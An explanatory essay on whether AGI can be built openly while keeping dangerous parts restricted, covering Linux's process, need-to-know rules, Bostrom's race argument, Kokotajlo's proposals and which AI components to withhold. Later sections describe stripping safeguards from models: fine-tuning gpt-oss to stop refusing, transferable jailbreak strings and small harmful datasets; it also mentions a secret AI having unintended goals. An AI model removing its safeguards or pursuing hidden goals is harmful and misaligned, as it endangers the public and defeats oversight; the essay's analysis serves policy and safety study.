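# Open contribution and restricted access in the development of dangerous AI

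## Why does open development conflict with restricted access?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains at about human level or above. Some people who expect someone to build AGI want a large, open community to develop it as *open source*, meaning published code that anyone may read, copy, change and run. Others think parts of it would be too dangerous to share freely, and would apply a *need-to-know* rule that lets people see restricted material only if their own task requires it. A project might try to combine the two approaches by keeping its dangerous parts in a *closed core* and leaving the rest open.

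In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) contrasted a top-secret project staffed by a select few with one run in the open, like Linux. The open project can draw on far more of the world's talent, they wrote, but unscrupulous people can also take its published concepts and tools and build something selfish or evil in private. They asked whether there was some "meaningful intermediary between these extremes", then turned to what they called a more modest goal, improving the odds that an AGI would be benevolent. They leaned towards openness and were themselves building OpenCog, an open-source AGI framework.

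### How an open project takes in work

Linux is a large example of open development, and its developers have documented how they work. The code of its kernel, the central part of the operating system, is in a public repository, which stores the files and the history of every change to them. A *contributor* is anyone who supplies code, data, computing power, tests or ideas, whether or not the project employs them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, about 2,000 developers take part each year. A new release comes out every two or three months, and a typical one contains about 13,000 changes.

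A contributor usually starts by posting a change, or patch, to a public mailing list, where other developers critique it. If the patch passes this review, it goes to a *maintainer*, a contributor with authority to accept or refuse changes in one area, such as networking or memory management. If the maintainer accepts it, they add it to their own version of the code. When a two-week "merge window" opens, the maintainers ask Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, to pull their collected patches into the official version. After the window closes, developers should send only fixes for six to ten weeks, while Torvalds puts out a test version about once a week until the release.

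Only Torvalds can merge patches into the official Linux kernel, but he relies on other people's judgement for most of them. Of more than 9,500 patches in one release, he chose 112 himself. The rest came through maintainers he trusts, who in turn trust the maintainers below them. Kernel developers call this the "chain of trust". They are strict about what goes into the code but let anyone read it.

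### How a need-to-know project shares work

The best-documented version of the opposite rule is the American system for classified information, governed by the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). *Need-to-know*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, uses the order's definition of the term as an official's determination that a prospective recipient requires specific classified information to carry out, or help with, an authorised government function. According to The IT Law Wiki, the recipient must also show that they are eligible and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and nobody may take the material off the agency's premises without permission.

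A security clearance alone does not entitle anyone to see a particular document. Someone with a clean record and a signed agreement still cannot see it if none of their tasks involve it.

Open development also lets people read the code before they have a task. A newcomer to Linux browses the list of known bugs and picks one. Andrew Morton, a senior kernel maintainer, advises beginners to make sure the kernel runs perfectly on every machine they can get, and no one can predict what problems that will reveal. Under need-to-know, somebody has to define the task and decide what a person must see to do it before granting access. Problems that nobody thought to assign may go unnoticed, because the people who might have found them never had the chance to look.

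### The step where they collide

A project could perhaps tolerate that loss. Testing creates a harder conflict, because kernel developers expect contributors to test their own changes before submitting them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Kernel patch submission checklist* says contributors should build the changed kernel with the relevant options switched on and off, and for several kinds of processor. They should run it and deliberately make memory requests fail to check how the new code handles the failures. They should also test it against the latest linux-next, a version that combines other contributors' pending changes.

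A person who wants to fix one network driver needs the whole kernel, nearly up to date, on a machine they control. An officer applying a need-to-know rule would give them only the driver, perhaps with a description of the parts it interacts with, and they couldn't do the work with that alone.

AI projects can run into the same problem. Marin is an open lab that trains AI models and publishes its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it goes. It invites newcomers to start by installing the code and running an experiment. Contributors then propose changes in public, and Marin expects them to confirm that automated checks pass before treating a change as ready for review. A secretive project could run checks like these on its own machines and send back only the results, but it is hard to see how a contributor could work out why a check failed without looking at what failed.

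Some contributions avoid the conflict. People can donate voice recordings or report a system's wrong answers without seeing its internals. But contributors usually need to read, run and test what they change, so the extent of the conflict depends largely on how much useful work can be done without that access.

### What an AI system consists of

For Linux, "the whole thing" means code. An AI system has more parts, and contributors may need several of them.

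The code is the instructions people write for preparing data, training the model and running it. The training data is the text, images or other material the model learns from. During training, the computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it without repeating the training.

The fourth ingredient is computing power, and training takes a lot of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Code, data and weights are files that cost almost nothing to copy, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to own and power. Even a radically open lab like Marin depends on whoever has them. It trained its first model on Google's chips, through a Google programme for researchers.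 According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the model beat a popular Meta model of the same size on 14 of 19 benchmarks.

An AI system has many parts, and it is not obvious which of them "open" should cover. Open-source licences have long required a program to be released in the form a programmer would want to modify. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* recounts that when the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, began work on a version for AI, nobody had a clear answer to what that form was. The Initiative settled on three requirements: the complete code for training and running the system, the weights, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

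Hardly any prominent model meets that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe. Most models that people call open are *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the code and data are public.

### Four permissions inside the word "open"

The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists the freedoms to run a program, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. The Open Source Initiative has a similar list for AI, with the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system. Both organisations require that everyone have all of the freedoms on their list. The foundation does not count a program as free if its developer withholds one of them or grants it only to some people. By either standard, a project with a closed core is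 not open source as a whole, though its open parts may be.

Open development combines four permissions, and it helps to consider them separately when a project has something to hide. To *read* is to see the code, data or weights. To *run* is to give the system inputs and get outputs. To *copy* is to hold a working version on a machine one controls. To *change* is to alter the system and have the alteration take effect. Existing products already grant these permissions in odd combinations.

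| | Read | Run | Copy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in one's own copy |
| Typical open-weight model | Weights yes, full data recipe no | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | Yes, with safeguards | No | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | No | Approved organisations only | No | No |
| Device that accepts only its maker's version of open code | Yes | Maker's version only | Yes | Not on that device |

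The two Claude rows describe the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mythos is therefore an example of *restricted access*, where only vetted people or organisations may use a system. Here, the restriction is on the permission to run. Customers of either version use the model through an interface that Anthropic controls and never receive a copy. This arrangement is called *structured access*, whether people use the system or study it.

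With ordinary open-source software, the four permissions come together because a developer has to download a program of any size to read it properly, and a developer who has downloaded all of it can also run it and change it. An interface can separate the permissions by giving developers some of them without the full download.

Copying is the only one of the four that nobody can undo. A company can stop a customer from running its model by closing their account, but it cannot recall a file from a stranger's hard drive. The Free Software Foundation regards this permanence as essential because it believes a freedom that the developer can revoke is not a real one. For people worried about a dangerous model, the same permanence is the main objection to releasing it.

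Under the foundation's definition, the freedom to publish a modified version does not include a right to take part in someone else's project. A developer can publish every line of code, refuse every patch, and still be fully open source. A project can therefore be open without accepting contributions. A closed core has to do the reverse and accept contributions from people who may not copy it.

### Counts of open and closed AGI projects

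Many AGI projects published their code before the current boom. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects, most of which published code, "enabling contributions from anywhere in the world". *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 projects. It found code online for 33 of them and none for 34, while the other five supplied code on request.

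The apparent retreat from openness mostly reflects a better search. The second survey found many small private companies that the first had missed, and most of the newly found projects had no public code. When the researchers added the missed projects to the 2017 figures, they got 70 projects for that year, 32 of them with code online. The share with public code is 46 per cent in both years.

"About half" is also a generous figure. A project counted as open if even a small part of its AGI code was online. A hobbyist's page on the code-hosting site GitHub counted as much as OpenAI or DeepMind, though the largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. The researchers also left out work on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading systems, unless its developers explicitly aimed at AGI.

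The five projects that gave out code on request come closest to an intermediary, but fear of misuse does not seem to have been the usual motive. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that two of them, Big Mother and Drayker, hoped to foster a collaborative community, while Cyc used the arrangement to attract customers. The Human Brain Project, a European consortium, did express concern that militaries could use open code to do harm.

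In December 2026 the strongest systems come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell the use of their best models and keep the weights to themselves. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score on 3 December that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, by the reckoning of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

### Three tests

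Suppose a project announces that it has found the middle way. There are three things to check.

One test is whether contribution stays broad, meaning that many people outside the organisation can change what the system does. Customers who type questions into a finished product don't count. A project doesn't need to match Linux's 2,000 developers a year, but it fails if a few dozen vetted employees write everything, no matter how much code it publishes afterwards.

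Another question is whether the dangerous part stays inside the closed core. Keeping the weights on a guarded server achieves little if outsiders learn enough to make their own. Under the Open Source Initiative's standard for data, a system is open when a skilled person has what they need to build a substantially equivalent one. The core is therefore closed only while skilled outsiders can't build an equivalent system.

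The last question is whether the delay is long enough to be useful. Secrets leak and rivals rediscover things, so a closed core probably does little more than delay access, and somebody has to use that delay. This is the reasoning behind *staged release*, in which a developer widens access in steps and leaves time between them to watch for harm and prepare defences. How much time is enough depends on the defence. Three months may be plenty to fix a software flaw, but it is far too short to develop and test a new vaccine.

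## Why do some people want AGI built openly and others in secret?

For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) surveyed 21 people in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington. They asked about the first AGI that could pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to pass for a person. Respondents estimated how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company built it. Opinions "diverged wildly", the researchers wrote. Four respondents put the chance above 60 per cent whoever the builder was. Only four gave the same estimate for all three builders, and the rest disagreed about which was the most dangerous.

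The survey had only 21 respondents, six of them PhD students. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, people who attend an AGI conference are also probably more optimistic than most about how soon human-level AI will arrive. Nobody in 2009 had anything close to AGI, so the respondents' figures were guesses, and their reasons are more useful. Some mainly feared AGI itself, while others feared the people who would control it.

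Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, calls these two worries the control problem and the political problem. The control problem is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people AI empowers to use it for the common good. Advocates of openness and of secrecy each think their approach would help with both.

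### Corruption and hidden errors

In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard (2008), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that the public needs to see the design of a superhuman AI. Officials act for voters and executives act for shareholders, and both can serve themselves at the expense of the people they represent. The usual protection is to let those people see what their agents do. Hibbard argued that whoever designs and pays for a superhuman AI is an agent for all of humanity, because the results will affect everyone. The law doesn't treat AI designers that way, and with so much at stake they would be intensely tempted to serve themselves.

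Hibbard also wanted more people looking for mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who favours closed silos for dangerous work, had proposed designing an AI that could be proved friendly towards humans, however much it later changed itself. Hibbard doubted that anyone could do this. Another researcher, Shane Legg, had produced a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Hibbard reasoned that because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, a guarantee about its intentions would require the guarantee Legg had ruled out. Without a proof, he thought the next best option was to have as many intelligent people as possible examine the design. He also thought that if someone did produce a proof, mathematicians would find its errors faster if it were public.

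Bostrom suggests that outsiders might help more with safety than with performance, because developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their system can do but much less about whether it is safe. Wishful thinking about safety can therefore last longer, and people who don't share the developers' optimism could correct it.

For these arguments to hold, outsiders must be able to read the design and probably run the system, but they may not need to keep a copy. An inspector in a guarded room could catch a corrupt designer or a bad proof. However, somebody would have to choose the inspector, and Hibbard wanted the design open to anyone who cared to study it.

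People who favour secrecy often point to nuclear and biological weapons, whose details governments have kept from the public, arguably to everyone's benefit. Hibbard thought this was a poor analogy because those weapons are only good for killing. An elite that used them would destroy productive capacity and lose its legitimacy, so it has reasons not to use them. An elite that used a superintelligent AI selfishly would avoid those losses and gain power, and it could use the AI to stop anyone else from building one.

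That is a good reason to worry about a secret AI, but publishing an AI's design doesn't make it safe. Hibbard admitted that malicious or incompetent people might use an open design to build harmful AIs, but he expected competent, benign developers to outcompete them and the good AIs to hold back the bad ones. He wrote that democracies had the best science and the most resources, and that they might have years or even decades between the first human-level AI and an explosive rise in intelligence.

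Ben Goertzel, who agrees with him about openness, expects much less time, and in an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), he predicted a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months of human-level AGI. Good AIs might also be unreliable at stopping bad ones. Bostrom points out that if many developers build on the same code, their AIs may share the same flaw and fail together. Attack may also be much cheaper than defence, as with his hypothetical example of a destructive microorganism that costs little to engineer and far too much to guard against. One of the groups able to make it is more likely to release it if there are many such groups acting independently.

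### Distrust of whoever holds the secret

Goertzel and Pitt described their preference for openness as an intuition and didn't try to prove it. They were sceptical of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They also thought a closed group would get weaker criticism. Programmers say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", but outside theorists can't find the flaws in a design they have never seen.

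They also didn't think a closed group could be relied on to keep a dangerous AGI out of bad hands. Somebody might subvert its leadership, outsiders might take the work by force, or a member might defect for money or power, or after a quarrel. They put very little trust in any group's confidence that this couldn't happen to it.

This distrust now attracts funding. In June 2026 the non-profit Sentient Foundation launched a $42 million programme for people building AGI in the open, arguing that a handful of corporations should not control the future of intelligence (Turner, *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*, 2026). The distrust also extends to rich people who promote openness. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a manifesto on the future of AI, Techdirt responded with *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), whose full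 headline calls him the last person anyone should trust to deliver it.

Publishing the code may not spread power very far, though. Bostrom argues that once everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, and that tends to belong to people and governments who are already rich. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes how developers now make AI more intelligent by using ever more computing power, data and electricity, so the systems are getting bigger and moving into larger data centres.

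If hardware is plentiful and AGI requires only one more idea, openness could concentrate power in a different way, because a small group could add the last insight to everybody else's shared research and build AGI first. Under complete secrecy, a group would have to make every discovery itself, which strongly favours large organisations.

### Does a lack of skill still protect anyone?

Goertzel and Pitt feared that terrorists, among others, might misuse open work by "forking" a project, which means copying its code and developing it separately. They were somewhat reassured that terrorist groups make little use of the plentiful knowledge about dangerous technologies that is already public. The people who join such groups tend not to be able to turn cutting-edge research into a working system.

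This answer was more convincing in 2012 than it is now. The open code of that time was an unfinished research framework, and anyone who stole it would still have had to finish the AGI, which few people could have attempted. A finished AGI can do the skilled work itself, so someone with a copy needs only enough expertise to start it up and can then ask it for help.

The change can come before AGI. Anthropic's limits on who may use Claude Mythos would make little sense if the model had no dangerous skills. Goertzel himself told Shapira that models like Mythos pose cybersecurity risks, and that an AI below human level could kill everyone if someone connected it to the wrong weapons.

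A would-be attacker still needs hardware to run the system and, for some attacks, materials and a laboratory. Most people also have no wish to commit mass murder. These obstacles may always have explained part of what Goertzel and Pitt observed, but the two said they had no way of estimating how much a lack of skill was protecting the world. It is therefore hard to say how much protection remains when AI supplies the skill.

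Goertzel later gave a reply that doesn't assume terrorists are incompetent. In *Transparent AGI* (2016), he argued that openness would change what people build, because a diverse community without a commercial goal would notice risks and promising ideas that a company would miss, and would probably produce a more robust and beneficial AGI. He accepted that a nasty group was more likely to get hold of an open system, but thought a well-meaning or profit-seeking group was more likely to have an accident with a closed one. He criticized people who consider only the danger of misuse.

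He allowed that there would be a reasonable case for secrecy if AGI depended on a simple trick that gave anyone who knew it dramatically better results, provided one trusted the people who knew it. But he expected AGI to be a complicated system with many parts, which would leak out of any company anyway as employees changed jobs. A decade later, closed companies are in the lead, which counts against any hope that open communities would build the strongest AI. Nobody has yet tested whether open communities would build a safer AGI.

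### How sharing code can tighten a race

The main argument for secrecy is about competition between developers, and it holds even if no terrorist ever obtains the code. Bostrom begins by noting that one developer may be ahead of others because it has better algorithms, more data or more computing power. If the leader publishes its algorithms and code, it loses its advantage in algorithms, and the others catch up except where they lack data or chips. This puts more developers near the front and shrinks the leader's margin.

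The leading team may need its lead for safety work that nobody can do in advance. Bostrom supposes that once the rest of the AI is working, designing and testing a way to control it takes six months. A team that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can stop for those six months and still be first, but a team that is only three months ahead would lose its lead to a rival that may skip the controls.

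Adding competitors makes this worse, because one reckless team is enough to cause harm. Suppose each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead without safeguards. The chance that at least one of *n* rivals does so is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41 per cent for five rivals and 88 per cent for twenty. Real developers watch and influence each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but a larger group also finds it harder to agree to wait.

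A narrow lead also makes it harder for a developer to run a safer system. If the safe version is a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a developer with a large lead can use it while looking for something better, but one with a narrow lead may be overtaken.

If the dangerous stage of AI development is far away, today's research will probably have spread by then whether or not it is published. A project could therefore start open and close later. Bostrom notes that this plan wouldn't satisfy some supporters of openness, who want assurance that no small group will monopolise AGI, because the project could close whenever it liked.

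Openness could also slow the race. Developers have less reason to cut corners if they believe they will share fully in the benefits even when someone else builds AGI first. Assuring them of this takes much more than publishing code, since a rival with the code but few chips might still expect to lose.

### What Bostrom would share

Bostrom considers several kinds of openness, and his worry about racing applies mainly to source code and scientific results. He doesn't assess data separately, but it is one of the few remaining differences between developers who share their algorithms, so by his reasoning publishing it would also narrow the gap between them.

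He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers should tell each other about risks and ways of controlling AI, and should let outside researchers help when this wouldn't expose sensitive information.

Openness about capabilities has mixed effects. If people know what AI can do and what developers expect next, they can prepare for it, and better forecasts of the risks might bring more investment in solutions. But the same information might make rivals race harder. A government that wanted to take over a leading project could also use it to determine when and where to step in, which could be good or bad depending on the government.

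Bostrom generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and how it is run. This openness helps projects whose aims appeal to many people. Rivals who expect to benefit from someone else's success also have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

A project could follow this advice by publishing its goals, safety methods and test results while keeping its code private. This would satisfy only part of the case for openness, because Hibbard wanted strangers to search the design itself for errors. The design is also what a competitor would most like to read. Letting people inspect it only on a guarded machine would stop them from taking a copy, but they could still remember its ideas and use them elsewhere.

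### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used to oppose openness because of the race argument. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explained why he had changed his mind. He guessed that AI companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep the AGI secret for longer, for fear of a public backlash or of being shut down, while using it to build more powerful successors.

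A few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small number of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to bring in experts, because each extra person might leak information. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was that a small group would have a superhuman AI and wrongly believe it had the goals they intended.

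If the AI turned out as intended, that group would have unprecedented power. Its members might plan to give it up, then worry about being put on trial for reckless decisions they had made earlier. Kokotajlo had once thought the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first, but he now expected even good people to be tempted by that power.

Kokotajlo had also come to think that secrecy did little to slow the race, because rivals would be going about as fast as they could whether or not anyone announced a milestone. The Manhattan Project hid its work from the US Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He expected that the Chinese Communist Party would likewise find out about a secret AGI project, while the American public would not.

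Kokotajlo's compromise is to tell the public what the latest systems can do while withholding the weights. Companies would publish their best internal test results once their systems reached an agreed level. They would also publish a "safety case", a document explaining why they believe they are not endangering people, and let employees criticise it without asking permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models companies were using internally, to look for signs of unintended goals and work on fixing them. He estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

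In the discussion below Kokotajlo's essay, one commenter objected that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Test results and access to the models could show competitors which line of research was working and help them raise money for it. Competitors could also train their own models on the models' answers. Another commenter thought monitoring would deal with most misuse among only 10,000 researchers, except perhaps in biology, and doubted that the researchers could generate enough text to help competitors much.

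A central question for this compromise is therefore how much the disclosures would speed up other companies, and Kokotajlo had no measurement of that. His historical example is good evidence that a foreign government may learn a secret, but weaker evidence that a smaller American company will learn it at the same time.

The plan would also leave the final decisions with the same few people, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. Outsiders could run the model and criticise its owners, but they could not change the model. The project would get much better scrutiny than a secret one, but not the broad contribution that Linux gets.

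### Goertzel in 2026

Goertzel still wants outsiders to help build AGI. He told Shapira that the most dangerous period would come between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people would try to use the new systems for their own ends. He thought a benevolent world government was an appealing idea that belonged in science fiction, and he saw two realistic possibilities for that period. Many different groups in every country could have AGI, or Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin could each control a large one.

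But publishing an AGI gives it to both sets of people. Trump, Xi and Putin could download the same code as everyone else and run it on far more chips. Goertzel hopes cooperation will win, because AIs that share ideas freely can solve more problems than AIs that hide things from each other. He said he had found a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate, well-designed AGI would probably stay compassionate as it improved itself, but no such argument that a nasty one would become kind.

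He plans to copy Linux's approach. He is launching a project called OpenBGI ("open beneficial general intelligence"), with a for-profit arm and a non-profit one. He doesn't expect to raise more money than OpenAI or Anthropic, and he thinks open code and a large developer community are the only way to beat them. Some of the computing power would come from people's phones and laptops. He also has a commercial interest in decentralisation, since his organisation pays developers in a cryptocurrency that was worth $541 million in total when he gave the interview.

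Goertzel is dismissive of attempts to slow AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down. Goertzel (2026) called the proposal "dubious" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. Shapira asked him what he would do with a dial that could make every AI research breakthrough in the world arrive twice as fast. Goertzel said he would turn it up, because he expected to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government anyway, and turning it up would make everything happen sooner.

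## Which parts of an AI system would have to be restricted?

Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) was an early attempt to sort the parts of an AGI project into those it could publish and those it should withhold. Like Bostrom, she expected openness about goals and forecasts to do good, so she concentrated on technical material. She thought papers and data were fairly safe to share, because working code is hard to reconstruct from them. She considered it "extremely unsafe" to release all the code needed to run an AGI, since anyone with enough computing power could then run it, but impractical to release none, because researchers want credit and want others to be able to check their results.

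As a compromise, she proposed that a project publish the objective function, which scores how well the system is doing, and withhold the optimisation code, which improves that score. The public could then check the AGI's objective without learning how to build the system.

Krakovna's list does not include weights. Goertzel and Pitt did not worry about weights in 2012 either; they worried about people forking source code. Large trained models have changed which parts would have to be restricted, and Krakovna's compromise no longer works. A language model spends much of its training predicting the next word of a text, and the public would learn almost nothing about how the finished system will treat them from the code that scores those predictions.

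### From source code to weights

By 2023 the debate had moved to weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) counted a model as open if its weights and its architecture, the code that lays out its structure, were public. Most of the other code had become easy to replace, since a competent programmer or a chatbot can write the code that runs a trained model.

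The weights also let people remove safeguards. Seger and colleagues report that users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could remove its safety filter by deleting one line of code. Attackers can also use one model's weights against another model. Researchers used two open-weight models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were secret.

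Somebody who has the training code but not the weights must pay to train the model. Seger and colleagues estimated that training a leading model in 2023 cost $10 million to $100 million, which only large technology companies, governments and well-funded start-ups could afford. But the cost of matching a given model falls quickly. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and by September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically available for $450,000. Training code that almost nobody can afford to use when a project publishes it may therefore be affordable to many people a few years later.

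Once a component has been disclosed, nobody can make it secret again, because people keep files and remember ideas. The risk from disclosing it can still grow or fade later, depending on what else outsiders obtain.

| Component | What an outsider could do with it | What else they would need | How the risk changes after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Train a similar model | Data, many chips, experience with large training runs | Grows as training gets cheaper |
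| Algorithmic insights | Train a better model for the same money | Chips, data, working training code | Grows with the outsider's computing power, fades when better methods arrive |
| Weights | Run the model, remove its safeguards, train it further | Hardware, a little code | Lasts, and can grow with better tools |
| Training data | Train a model, or read any hazardous material directly | Code and chips for training, nothing for reading | Lasts |
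| Fine-tuning recipes | Improve a model at a chosen subject, or stop it refusing requests | Weights, suitable examples, some chips | Grows with each stronger open-weight model |
| Agent software | Let a model use tools and work through long tasks | Access to a capable model | Grows with each stronger model |
| Test results | See which methods work and how far ahead a rival is | Staff and chips to act on the information | Usually fades as the results go out of date |

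### Data, recipes and agent software

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, a team at the company tried to make it as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team used, which gives a fair idea of what an attacker would want.

Some of the biology data that Wallace and colleagues used was public, but they also had an internal dataset on tacit laboratory knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. They made another dataset by having a model insert errors into laboratory protocols, and used it to train gpt-oss to find the errors. They note that assembling some of this material probably takes more expertise than a novice has. Krakovna's judgement that data is relatively safe to share therefore seems right for ordinary web text, most of which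 people can already get, but wrong for small expert datasets like these.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. To stop gpt-oss refusing requests, the team fine-tuned it with rewards for complying with unsafe ones. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and it kept its general abilities. Making it better at biology took more work. The team assumed an attacker with strong engineering skills, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, though not enough to train such a model from scratch. They published only an outline of their method and did not release the altered weights.

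Removing safeguards can take far fewer resources. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write these examples. Only one capable group has to do this, because it can then post the altered model for people without the skills to do it themselves.

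Recipes can also make a model more capable in general. Companies first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it to solve problems. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical scores for predicting text but got 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A leaked recipe for reinforcement learning might therefore improve open weights that people downloaded long ago.

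Similarly, the danger of agent software depends on the model it runs. Agent software gives a model tools such as a web browser and lets it work through a task in many steps. OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially improved models' scores on biology risk tests, whereas Wallace and colleagues gained little from better agent software in cybersecurity. A project could publish a harmless agent program that became much more dangerous a year later, with no change to its code, because someone had released a stronger model to run in it.

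### Test results

Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish their best internal test results. A recent assessment of Anthropic illustrates why they hesitate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), includes METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

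That reason covers both safety and commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's findings.

Companies sometimes decide that publishing information about their models is worthwhile despite what it reveals to competitors. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict text, hoping that developers would use such figures to set shared safety limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Anthropic then published its own figures.

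### Algorithms and computing power

Anthropic's reply also bears on which secrets matter most. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Outsiders had usually overestimated the computing power used. Yet Kaplan thought computing power was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

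These two views are compatible because researchers need computers to find out which of their ideas work. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that presumably went on serving customers, but some paid for experiments. A rival who learned the results could skip many of those experiments and pay only for the final run.

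A simple model suggests how far extra people can make up for a lack of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

An open community with ten times as many researchers as a company and the same computing power would progress 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. With only a tenth of the company's computing power, it would progress 10^0.1, or about 1.26, times as fast. The exponents are uncertain, and the estimates hold only if the extra people are as useful as the company's own. Still, a community short of computing power may gain more from learning a secret insight than from adding another thousand volunteers.

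Some insights would be of little use to a small group. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little or nothing in small training runs but help in large ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Keeping such techniques secret mainly holds back governments and rival companies, since a lone criminal couldn't afford to use them.

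Kaplan's figures raise a problem for people who would publish algorithms and control the chips instead. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, discusses Plan A, a proposal based on the idea that algorithms could safely be public if somebody monitored every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN wrote that if a leading model needs less than 10²⁶ operations, unmonitored clusters may already be sufficient, or may soon be. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones. His caution is fair for current models, but better algorithms would keep lowering the amount of computing that a monitor had to look for.

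### Marginal risk

How dangerous a component is depends on what people already have. A fine-tuning recipe is useless to someone with no model to tune, and publishing one set of weights adds little if a better set is already online. *Marginal risk* is the harm that sharing something adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the first full account of how to assess it, in six steps:

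1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

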